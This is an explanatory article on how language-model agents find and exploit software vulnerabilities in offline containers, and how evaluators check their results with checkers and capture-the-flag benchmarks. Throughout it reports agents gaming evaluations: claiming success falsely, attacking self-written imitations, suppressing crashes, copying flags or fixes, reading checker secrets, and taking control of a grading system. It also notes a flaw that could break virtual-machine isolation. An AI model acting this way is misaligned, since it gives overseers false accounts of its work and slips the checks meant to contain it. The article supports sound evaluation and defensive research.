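# Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Development by Language Models in Isolated Environments

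## What a network-isolated workspace allows and what it blocks

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let outsiders do things the programs' makers never meant to allow. Human specialists have long found these mistakes and written code to exploit them. Language models now do part of this work, and they can do it on a computer with no internet connection.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup used at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers start a container, a closed-off compartment on a computer, and isolate it from the internet and other systems. They put a program and its source code inside, then give the model a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Typically the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, runs the program to check for them, and repeats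 this as needed, sometimes adding logging or using a debugger. It finishes by reporting either that it found no bug or that it found one, with an input that demonstrates the bug and steps to reproduce it. In almost every case, no one intervenes between the prompt and the report.

So a good deal of security work happens in that container without a network. We need some vocabulary to describe exactly what that work is and what the missing network prevents.

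### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the time in between

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid. For example, a photo viewer on a laptop opens picture files that arrive by email or from the web, and the laptop's owner expects it only to display them. A flaw in the viewer could let someone send a specially built picture file that makes the viewer run commands of the sender's choice.

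The US standards agency, NIST, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. The one that best fits the photo viewer describes a flaw or weakness that "could be exploited to violate the system security policy". CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, adds in *Vulnerability* that the policy may be implicit. This matters because probably nobody wrote a rule that pictures may not run commands. CERT/CC also counts bad configuration and bad design as sources of vulnerabilities, whereas the photo viewer's flaw is in its code.

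Someone who suspects the flaw might first make a picture that crashes the viewer. This is a proof of concept, which triggers the vulnerability without giving the sender control. It takes further work to make an exploit, a picture that makes the viewer run the sender's code or reveal a private file. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) write in *ExploitGym* that a vulnerability is "not yet an attack". In their large set of test tasks for AI agents, the agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into a working exploit.

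The distance between the two can be large. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that a great many services use to process video, and could crash the software with it. But the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes where they do not belong, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to get from there to a functioning exploit. (Labels vary in the literature. Wang and colleagues call the triggering input a "proof of vulnerability", and Carlini and colleagues sometimes write "proof-of-concept exploit" for what their agents hand in.)

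The flaw in the photo viewer is a zero-day while its makers don't know about it. Once they release a fix, it becomes an N-day. The flaw is then public, but attackers can still exploit it on any laptop whose owner has not installed the update. The time between the release of the fix and its installation is the patch gap. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because everyone knows the flaw exists and the fix shows where to look.

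Some threat analysts use "zero-day" more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only vulnerabilities that attackers used before a fix was public, and reports 90 of them in 2025. A flaw that a model finds in a laboratory and researchers privately report to the maintainers would not be included. Because this count measures attacks, it can't be compared with counts of discovered vulnerabilities.

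### Memory corruption and address randomisation

Many serious vulnerabilities come from mishandled memory. When the photo viewer opens a file, it sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, to hold the picture. If the file declares a small picture but contains a lot of data, and the viewer doesn't compare the two, the surplus runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI, lists corrupted data, exposed secrets, crashes and unauthorised code execution as possible results. The result depends on what gets overwritten and how much control the attacker has over the new contents. Random surplus usually just crashes the program. Programmers can avoid the problem by using languages that check such boundaries automatically, but operating systems and browsers are still written largely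 in C and C++, which do not. Attackers exploit these memory errors, which accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days counted by Charrier and colleagues. The remainder included different kinds of mistakes, such as login checks that an attacker can bypass.

A mitigation is a defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them, and address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is among the most widespread. An exploit often needs the address of a particular location in memory so that it can steer the program there. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* explains that the system places key memory areas at different addresses each time a program starts, and that most modern Linux distributions do this by default. The photo viewer still has its flaw, but the sender of the malicious picture no longer knows which address to use. PaX, the Linux security project behind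 the original design, reasoned that an attacker who cannot make the program reveal its layout can only guess or use brute force. An exploit therefore often needs a second vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues describe the same defence in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where an attacker who can write anywhere in the kernel's memory still needs another flaw that leaks addresses to know where to write. Security researchers use the term "primitive" for a partial capability like this, such as being able to read or write memory.

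An agent can use a debugger inside a container to see every address in its own copy of the photo viewer, but address randomisation changes them each time the program starts, and they differ on other computers. An exploit that hard-codes them works for only one run. A useful exploit has to find the addresses each time it runs, and the agent can test this without an outside machine by restarting the program and trying again.

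### The agent and the place where it works

A language model alone produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, issuing commands, reading their results and deciding what to do next. The software that runs this loop and supplies the tools, prompts, time limits and workspace is called the harness. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A harness can run another company's model. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran GLM-5.1, which Anthropic did not make, in Claude Code. When people describe a model's hacking ability, they are describing what the model and harness can do together in a given amount of time.

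The harness, the main program that runs the test, is also separate from the workspace. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for the testing software Inspect, explains that the harness handles the model's request to use a tool, while the resulting shell commands or Python code often run in a dedicated environment. The results must then go back to the model, so an isolated workspace has at least one communication channel even when it has no network.

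Containers and virtual machines are two common kinds of workspace. A container is a set of restrictions that the operating system places on some of its programs so that they can access only their own files and network devices. It shares the kernel with the computer it runs on. A virtual machine separates programs more thoroughly, because software imitates an entire computer and a complete operating system with its own kernel runs on top. Cloud companies use virtual machines to separate customers who share hardware but do not trust each other. The test tasks of Wang and colleagues use both. Ordinary programs such as FFmpeg run in containers, as does the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, but each connection to a Linux kernel task gets its own virtual machine. This makes sense because an agent that attacks a kernel will probably crash it several times, and crashing a shared kernel would stop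 everything else running on it.

Removing network access is technically easy. *None network driver*, a page in the manual for the widely used container system Docker, describes a setting that leaves a container with only the loopback device, an internal connection between programs on the same machine. A web server and a program that attacks it can then run in the same container and exchange messages much as they would over a real network, without any traffic leaving the container.

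Commercial products offer the same arrangement to ordinary customers. In the workspace provided by Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, internet access is "completely disabled" and the model cannot download software packages. It can still run shell commands, write and edit files, and execute programs. After each command, it receives the printed output, any error messages and a code that shows whether the command succeeded. The user can upload files at the start and download whatever the model copies into an output folder. The container has only one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of storage, but later requests can reopen it for up to 30 days, so a long job can continue across conversations.

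How much security work such a machine supports depends heavily on what its operator has installed. Anthropic's list of installed software leans towards data analysis. The container used by Carlini and colleagues also had no internet access, but it held a ready-to-run target with its source code, and the model could use debuggers on the target.

### What the missing network changes

A workspace may be isolated in one sense and open in another. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model may use and whether it may run code at all. Host isolation stops the model from breaking out into the computer that runs the workspace. Network isolation controls its contact with other systems, including the internet. A model whose container has no network connection of its own may still be able to reach the web through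 another tool. For example, Anthropic's customers can switch on web search alongside the code execution tool, and the search results then pass through the container for filtering.

The table covers the stricter case, in which the agent has no other tool with network access. Each row pairs something that isolation blocks with the closest thing it allows.

| Blocked | Left open |
|---|---|
| Contact with other machines | Contact between programs inside the workspace |
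| Downloading packages, source code or documentation | Using what the operator installed, what the user uploaded and what the model learned in training |
| Probing or attacking a live target | Compiling, running, debugging and attacking a local copy |
| Sending data to third parties | Returning text and files to the user |

A network-isolated workspace still allows much of the work. Losing downloads is a problem when the agent lacks a tool or needs to read about a flaw that became public after its training. It matters much less in the search for a zero-day, since no web page describes a flaw that nobody has found yet. For that, the agent needs the program, ideally its source code, and a way to run it, all of which fit in a container. Isolation is a more serious limit when the target is a live server, because the server has its own configuration and defences, and an agent that cannot reach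 it has to work from a copy that may differ.

Isolation is appealing as a safeguard because it seems to reduce an agent's possible actions to a list. Without it, an agent with a shell and an internet connection can do almost anything a person at a keyboard can, and no one can list the possibilities in advance. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for restricting both files and network, since an agent that an attacker has taken over could otherwise send out the user's secret keys, or break out of its confinement and reach the network. It argues that with both restrictions in place, the agent can run commands without asking for permission each time. In its guidance for Claude Code, Anthropic is more cautious about restrictions that cover only shell commands. It considers them insufficient for fully unattended runs and suggests layering them inside a container or virtual machine.

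Working offline also lets security researchers study a vendor's software without attacking its servers. Carlini and colleagues did this with closed-source browsers and operating systems, entirely offline and under the rules the vendors set for outside bug hunters.

The argument for isolation as a safeguard is that an agent affects the world only through the actions available to it, and in an isolated workspace it can only run commands and change files in a compartment that the operator can delete. By this reasoning, the agent is a tool with a bounded set of actions, more like a compiler than an intruder, and the worst outcome is a ruined compartment.

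This argument depends partly on the software that isolates the compartment, which can have vulnerabilities of its own. Claude Mythos Preview found one in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart. The flaw would let a malicious virtual machine write into the memory of a process on the host computer, though the model did not manage to build a working exploit from it. Even if the isolation holds perfectly, the argument assumes that limiting what the agent can do also limits what can happen as a result. The last row of the table gives reason to doubt this, because the agent returns its files to a user whose own computer is very likely online.

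## How an agent learns offline whether an attempt worked

A model that reads the photo viewer's source code may be confident that the viewer mishandles large pictures and still be wrong. The agent can find out for itself by running the viewer in its isolated workspace.

### Guess, test, observe, revise

Suppose the agent suspects that a picture with more data than it declares will overflow the viewer's buffer. It builds one and opens it in the viewer, which rejects the file. The agent adds logging to its copy of the viewer, recompiles it and learns that an earlier step rejects any file with a wrong checksum. It corrects the checksum and tries again. This time the viewer crashes, and a debugger shows the line of code where the crash occurred.

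Every step of this runs locally, and the same loop works for any target that the operator can copy into the workspace. A copy is in some ways better to practise on than the real system, because a failed attempt often takes only seconds, no administrator notices it, and the agent can restart the target after every crash. But if the agent can edit its copy, an attempt may succeed only on the edited version. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests how far agents get with known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, lets agents rebuild the target as they like but scores every attempt on untouched copies.

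### What each kind of checker proves

Evaluators still have to decide how to score the viewer's crash. They can't examine each of several thousand attempts by hand, so they use a checker, a program that tests whether an attempt succeeded. Checkers differ a lot in what they can prove about an attempt.

The usual tool for detecting memory corruption is a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer (ASan). Programmers switch it on when they compile a program, and it adds checks that stop the program and print a report if a memory access falls outside the permitted area. Without it, the photo viewer might overwrite a few bytes next to its buffer and keep running. Carlini and colleagues consider ASan a practically perfect filter for false bug reports from a model. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. Several hundred runs of Claude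 Mythos Preview on FFmpeg also produced no false alarms.

An ASan report proves that a memory error happened on this input and in this build, but not that an attacker could do anything with it. The test program may have privileges no attacker would have, mitigations may block exploitation, and some errors expose only a single byte. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for vulnerabilities and then, for these reasons, tests them with two checkers in sequence. In a scan of 50 widely used open-source projects, the system flagged 17,574 candidates. For 1,212 of them it produced a proof that violated a security rule in a test setup, and it produced 510 proofs that gave an attacker a concrete capability against a realistic installation. The share that passed the last step varied widely, and for the operating system FreeBSD it was only 3 of 180. A rejection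 shows only that this particular proof failed, so the other 177 flaws may still be exploitable.

A crash also doesn't show which flaw caused it. If the flaw is an N-day, the checker can run the same input on two builds of the program, one from before the fix and one from after. If only the old build crashes, the input very probably triggers the flaw that the fix removed. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) mentions two possible explanations for a crash in both builds, that the fix is incomplete or that the agent has hit a different flaw. Either would be a valuable find. A less useful possibility is that the test would crash any version.

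*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examined a published collection of attempts by a language-model system to reproduce 102 known flaws. In 30 cases that showed a sign of success, Chen could compare the result with a patched build. In 20 of them, the same sign appeared on the patched build, which suggests the flaw didn't cause it. One script crashed an encryption library by passing it an empty value, which crashes every version, and a comment in the script described this as a simulation. The figure of 20 is probably somewhat too high, because some of the "patched" builds relied on discontinued systems that never received the fix. It also comes from a single collection. Comparison with a patched build still catches errors that a crash detector alone misses, but it isn't possible for a zero-day, because no patched build exists yet.

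Other checkers test for what an attacker would gain. The harness hides a flag, a long random string, where the agent should be able to read it only by breaking the target's security, and the agent has to submit it. The flag is too long to guess, so a correct submission is strong evidence that the agent got in. It doesn't show how, because the agent could have used a different flaw from the intended one or found the flag in a carelessly placed file. The browser-engine tasks in ExploitGym use flags in this way.

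Flags are less suited to testing partial capabilities, such as reading memory that should be out of reach. An exploit with a hard-coded address could return the right answer once. To rule this out, a checker can place a fresh random number at a fresh address, check whether the exploit returns it, and repeat the test with new values. Lee and Brumley run three rounds, and an exploit has to pass all of them. If the number has 32 bits, a guess has about a one in four billion chance of passing a single round. But the rule also penalises unreliable exploits, since one that works half the time passes all three rounds only one time in eight.

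### How repeated attempts add up

With an automatic checker, an operator can let the agent fail many times and keep only what works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 0.05), someone who can pay for 50 attempts (*k* = 50) has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success.

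The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. At $20 per attempt and *p* = 0.05, that is $400. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000, or less than $20 a run. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this number makes sense only "with full hindsight", since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, the expected cost of finding one is close to $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was several hundred dollars.

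This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they usually share a model, a prompt and a target, and they tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose an agent's average success rate across 100 programs is 5%. If the rate is 5% on every program, the agent will succeed on about 92 of them when given 50 attempts at each. If it always succeeds on five programs and never on the other 95, the average is still 5%, but the same number of attempts will produce success on only five. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between, and for a given average, unequal success rates always lower the number of programs on which the agent succeeds.

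*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides data that show the effect. Its agents had to reproduce 30 known flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices, given only each flaw's catalogue number and internet access, which they needed to download the devices' software. Five models made three attempts at each flaw, and 16 of the 450 runs (3.6%) succeeded. If every run had been equally likely to succeed, the agents should have reproduced about 13 of the 30 flaws at least once. Instead, all 16 successes were on five flaws, and all 375 runs on the other 25 failed. Another hundred runs of the same kind on those 25 might well have failed too.

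Operators can vary the attempts. Carlini and colleagues first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then tell each agent to concentrate on a different file. This mainly keeps hundreds of agents from reporting the same flaw.

### How many accepted candidates are real

Repeated attempts produce more false alarms as well as more successes. If 2% of 10,000 candidate flaws are real, 200 are real and 9,800 are false. A checker that accepts every real flaw and only 2% of the false ones still accepts 196 false ones, so about half of the candidates it accepts are wrong.

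It is plausible that 2% of candidates are real. In the scan by Shakevsky and colleagues, 510 proofs passed the stricter checker, about 3% of the candidates, though more of the candidates may have been real.

| Checker applied to the 10,000 candidates | Real accepted | False accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 2% of false candidates | 200 | 196 | 49% |
| Two such checkers with independent errors | 200 | 4 | 2% |
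| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Error rates measured by Chen | 120 | 5,390 | 98% |

The bottom row shows the effect of a very bad checker. Many of the scripts Chen audited had a built-in test that printed a message if the vulnerability had supposedly triggered. When checked against the patched builds, these messages had appeared in 60% of the genuine cases and 55% of the others. Chen had only 30 cases, so the rates are rough. But even at the favourable end of both error margins, about 95% of the accepted candidates in this example would be false.

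A second checker helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first, but much less if both rely on the same model's judgement, because a report that misled the model once may mislead it again.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Suppose a photo-sharing website lets any visitor open a private album by changing a number in the page's address. The program runs normally and touches no forbidden memory, so ASan reports nothing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect means of validation doesn't work for logic flaws like this one. Such flaws can be as serious as memory corruption. A login bypass that exposed more than 212,000 devices was one of the cases that motivated Shakevsky and colleagues.

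Checking for crashes can also miss some low-level mistakes. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in a browser's just-in-time compiler rarely cause a crash, because the compiler produces wrong code without making a memory error itself.

Evaluators build a checker for each kind of harm. To test for unauthorised file reading, the harness of Shakevsky and colleagues puts a secret in a file and accepts a proof only if it returns the secret. To test for a login bypass, an intermediary in front of the protected pages releases a secret when a request gets through without logging in. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes similar checkers for JavaScript packages. An attempt to inject code, for example, must call a particular marker function. For injected system commands, its harness deletes the marker files before each attempt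 so that a leftover file can't count as a new success.

Tests on websites with user accounts need more care. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that no universal detector exists for flaws that let users see or change data that isn't theirs. Checkers that compare how similar two web pages look often raise false alarms, so the paper uses planted markers and the state of the database instead. The order of the tests can still change the result. If one test deletes a photo album that another test needs, the second fails for an unrelated reason. Writing each test to undo its own changes prevents this.

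These checkers all depend on someone stating in advance what must not happen. That is easy for a rule like "no one may read this file" but hard for the unwritten rules of a particular business. The checkers can also contain mistakes, so Shakevsky and colleagues review each one by hand. They argue that this is far less work than reviewing every finding, because one checker for code execution covers many kinds of flaw. Their set does not yet cover attacks that run in a visitor's browser.

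### Claims of success without success

The report an agent usually writes at the end of its work may be wrong. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk about training models for security work, Brumley (2026) said that models readily claim to have hacked something without demonstrating it. He recommends ignoring the claim and requiring an input that a separate program can run. Naming a suspicious function does not count as success, because a lucky guess would look the same as a real discovery.

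An agent can learn offline whether an attempt worked only if the test is separate from the agent's own output. One script in Chen's audit printed its success message every time, without checking whether anything had happened. Another attack in the collection worked, but its script reported a failure because it looked for a file that the attack never created.

When no mechanical test is available, some researchers use a second model as a judge. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) gives GPT-5.1 an agent's test and the log of its run, and asks whether the test triggers the vulnerability. Because the judge can be wrong, the researchers keep its output for manual inspection. Carlini and colleagues also give finished reports to a new agent and ask it to confirm that the bug is real and interesting, mainly to discard bugs that are real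 but trivial. Human specialists then validate the reports before they go to the maintainers. In 198 reports that people checked, they agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89% and were within one level in 98%, so overstatement wasn't a large problem at this stage.

Another way to measure false claims is to give the agent something with no vulnerability in it. In *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an offline agent compared old and new versions of Linux software and tried to identify the flaw that each update had fixed. Five of the updates fixed no known security flaw, although three changed real code, in one case 727 functions. The agent correctly named no vulnerability in any of the five. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that invented a flaw 45% of the time would still pass all five tests about once in 20 tries.

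### Passing the checker without doing the task

An agent can also produce a genuine result that doesn't show the target is vulnerable. He and colleagues saw this in 204 of 450 runs (45%). When the agents could not get a device's software to run, they often wrote a small imitation with the same kind of flaw and attacked that instead. The crashes were genuine and the reports convincing, but the device's own software never ran. A checker that looked only for a crash would have accepted many of these runs. He and colleagues gave no credit for running or attacking the target unless the real software was involved, and they required saved files and logs as evidence. A language model scored that evidence, so some individual verdicts may be wrong.

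An isolated workspace that already contains the target removes much of the temptation, but some shortcuts remain. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) examines the reverse task, in which an agent has to repair a flaw and the checker tests whether a known input still crashes the program. Agents can pass by suppressing the crash without repairing the flaw. For example, a function in the programming language PHP crashed on an unusual mixture of inputs. A patch that rejects all mixtures stops the crash and passes the older tests, but it also breaks programs that use legitimate mixtures. Le and colleagues therefore add the tests that the original developers wrote for their own fix. They also run each crashing input ten times, since some flaws trigger only occasionally.

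Answers can also leak. Agents with web access sometimes looked up the published fix and copied it. Cutting off network access prevents this, but the project's version history in the workspace may still contain the fix, which the operator has to remove.

When the task is to find vulnerabilities, the simplest shortcut is to submit the same easy crash repeatedly. Brumley groups crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them and counts each group once. He also advises against accepting only the flaw the evaluator had in mind, because real programs contain others. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, the competing systems found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted.

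Evaluators usually discover such shortcuts by watching agents take them. Early versions of *ExploitBench* let an agent read the checker's secrets from disk, or exit with an error code that looked like a crash. Lee and Brumley closed both routes, and they now audit every transcript automatically and inspect some by hand. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty systems, uses a judge model to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Runs above 0.85 typically involve a deliberate plan to pass the checks without making the intended repair, and the researchers separately count those that also earned the reward. In an earlier version of the tasks, one agent gained the ability to run its own code on the grading system, after which a passing grade from that system would not have been evidence of a repair.

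## Capture-the-flag evaluations

Evaluators have tested security agents mainly on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which come from hacking competitions for people. Each task has a flag hidden behind a deliberate flaw in a small program, website or file. The solver has to find the flaw, exploit it and submit the flag. These tasks suit an isolated workspace because a program can check the flag instantly and everything the solver needs usually fits in a few containers.

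### What a task looks like

Competitions sort their tasks into categories. In binary exploitation, the solver must take control of a flawed compiled program. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, for example to learn which password it accepts. Cryptography tasks contain a badly designed or misused cipher, and web tasks contain a website with a security hole. Many competitions also have a forensics category, where the flag is hidden in data such as a disk image, and a miscellaneous category.

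*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes a web task called MOTP, short for "multiple one-time password". The solver gets the source code of a site whose login page asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. One of the supplied files reveals the username and password, and the site checks the codes so loosely that it can accept a value of the wrong type. Together, these flaws let the solver log in without knowing any of the codes. The supplied copy contains only a dummy flag and the real one is on a separate server, so the solver has to carry out the attack as well as understand it.

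A CTF task is normally scored only as solved or unsolved. To give partial credit, Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions. MOTP has five, starting with which file contains the login details and ending with the flag. In one run, GPT-4o misidentified the file containing the faulty code check but answered the other four correctly, scoring 4/5.

### How a run works

In the Cybench setup, the agent works in a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. Any server it has to attack runs in another container on the same internal network. In the original tests, the agent could take at most 15 steps, each with one command and its output. Other evaluations limit spending instead. For example, *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) stopped each attempt at about $3. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task however close it was to the flag, so scores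 obtained under different limits are hard to compare.

The usual scores are pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, and pass@*k*, the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves three tasks every time, three others once each, and four never. It succeeds in 12 of 30 attempts, so its average pass@1 is 40%. It solves six of the ten tasks at least once, so its pass@3 is 60%.

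An evaluator who has made more than *k* attempts at a task can use all of them to estimate pass@*k*. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and *k* = 3, this is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The same task contributes only 20% to pass@1. Pass@1 shows how reliable an agent is, while pass@*k* shows what it can achieve with repeated attempts.

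### Scores from 2023 to 2026

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The tasks are easy, and the set's creators took an average of 3.5 minutes per task. GPT-4 solved 40 of them (Milner, Shao and colleagues, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, 2026). By December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues had reached 95% (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*), compared with 29% and 72% in earlier work that year. They used different prompts, more tools in the container and repeated attempts, without an elaborate harness. The earlier scores had probably understated what language models could do.

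*NYU CTF Bench* (2024) moved up to university level, with 200 tasks from New York University's annual competition. These were chosen from 568 tasks and checked by hand to confirm that they still worked, but Lee and colleagues later found problems, such as missing files, in 26 tasks. Such faults can lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Cybench, also from 2024, contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks in one attempt. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

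By April 2026, Cybench was too easy for the strongest models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 Cybench tasks, and all 350 succeeded, for a pass@1 of 100%. In the model's system card, which describes its pre-release tests, Anthropic attributes the omission of the other five tasks to infrastructure constraints. It also reports correcting grading errors that had marked successful attempts as failures. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the strongest models, and it is deciding whether to keep reporting CTF results. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) also found continued improvement on CTF tasks, along with a significant improvement in simulated network attacks.

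Milner and colleagues got much lower scores on Cybench in the same year. They tested six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the median model recovered the flag in 36% of its runs. They used a different harness and capped spending at $3 per attempt. In at least one run, the agent could not reach its target server. These differences in setup probably explain much of the gap between 36% and 100%.

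### Why evaluators remove internet access

After a competition, participants often publish their solutions, known as write-ups. Agents with web access can copy these, just as they can copy published fixes, so evaluators often block access even when they aren't worried about what the agent might attack.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect by adding web search to an existing agent and running it on 180 of the NYU tasks with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With up to three attempts per task, the success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up. One agent installed a public software package that contained the flags for the entire benchmark. The increase amounts to about 62 more solved tasks across the three models, so cheating could account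 for all of it. The effect may be smaller in other setups, because this agent always began with a web search. The models were also fairly old.

Zhang and colleagues found no such jump in 2024. With three attempts per task, web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20.0% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 15.0%. Each change amounts to one task out of 40.

More recent evidence comes from software-engineering benchmarks, where agents repair or extend programs instead of attacking them. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with and without network access on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. A panel of judge models checked the logs for shortcuts, such as downloading the project's official fix. The table gives percentages of all runs, and its last two columns cover only the runs in which a shortcut helped the agent succeed.

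| Model | Pass@1, online | Pass@1, offline | Shortcut helped, online | Shortcut helped, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 35.7% | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 63.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 26.3% |

Without the network, successes with a shortcut fell by 21 to 46 percentage points, but overall scores fell by only 9 to 13. The agents could apparently solve many of these tasks by themselves and looked up the answer anyway. Shortcuts were much less useful on DeepSWE, a second software-engineering benchmark, where they helped in at most 8% of runs and disconnecting the network lowered scores by less than five points.

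The agents tried to find shortcuts about as often after losing network access as before. Ludwig and colleagues had removed later versions of the code from the containers but could not remove what the models remembered from training. An instruction to work out the solution independently reduced attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual from at least 59% of runs to at most 14%, and brought the online scores to within about two points of the original offline scores. An instruction can therefore achieve much of what a network block does, as long as the model follows it.

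### Solutions the model remembers

Models also memorise solutions to CTF tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that, on the NYU tasks, Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored no points in the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended. In one run that Milner and colleagues examined, the agent failed to download the program it was supposed to analyse, but then called the task "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

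It is harder to measure how much memorized solutions raise scores overall. Lee and colleagues compared the NYU tasks with tasks from five competitions still under way in 2025, whose solutions could not have been in the training data. The average success rate was 14.4% on the NYU tasks and 6.3% on the new ones. The new tasks may have been harder, although the competitions had broadly similar public difficulty ratings. Lee and colleagues call the comparison suggestive.

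In another test, two models were told not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Some of the 14 lost solutions had probably been remembered, but the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security techniques, so memory may not explain the entire drop.

### What a high score shows

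A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it, so Milner and colleagues traced 1,056 recovered flags through the logs of four benchmarks. The agent had carried out an attack for 72.9% of the flags and had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, which human reviewers confirmed. The logs showed neither for the remaining 16.2%, and this share was 31.0% on Cybench. Judge models made most of these classifications. Security researchers who checked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solution" classifications and 86.7% of the classifications of flags that appeared without a demonstrated attack.

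Removing internet access would have prevented few of the unsupported successes, because only 17 involved memory or an outside source. In 151, the task itself exposed the flag. One example is Robust CBC, a Cybench task that took the first human team almost 25 hours to solve. In 2024 no model could solve it, even with hints. In the 2026 tests all six models recovered the flag, but it was directly exposed and none of them carried out the intended attack, so the higher scores are not evidence of improvement in cryptography.

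Solving a CTF task honestly is also limited evidence of a model's ability on real software. Wang and colleagues describe CTF tasks as synthetic vulnerabilities in relatively small codebases, which is why their ExploitGym keeps the flag but uses real flaws. When a task consists of a few short files, there is little to search. Planting flaws in a large program doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) used 14 flaws that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had planted in the web server Nginx. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of them, with up to 15 attempts at each. But the researchers had given the model the files containing each flaw and told it which kind of memory error to cause, so it never had to search the whole program.

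People who attempt a CTF task know that it has a solution, and they can use its category to judge roughly where to look. Someone who examines a real program has no such guarantee and has to decide when to give up. CTF scores don't usually measure false alarms, because every task contains something to find. An agent that suspects a flaw in every file can do well on these tasks, but the maintainers of a real project would soon stop reading its reports.

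### A cheap lower bound

CTF tasks are still useful for cheaply establishing the minimum an agent can do. With a limit of $3 per attempt, one pass through all 40 Cybench tasks costs at most $120 in model fees. Solving an unfamiliar task without help establishes that minimum, and the agent might do more with a better harness or more attempts, as happened with InterCode-CTF.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) seems to give the opposite advice: to treat results on public benchmarks as an upper bound, because a model may remember the answers. Both views are reasonable, since tight limits and weak harnesses lower scores, while remembered answers and exposed flags raise them. A CTF score is a dependable lower bound only after the evaluator has excluded successes that relied on remembered answers or exposed flags. When Milner and colleagues counted only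 flags backed by an executed attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and their ranking changed.

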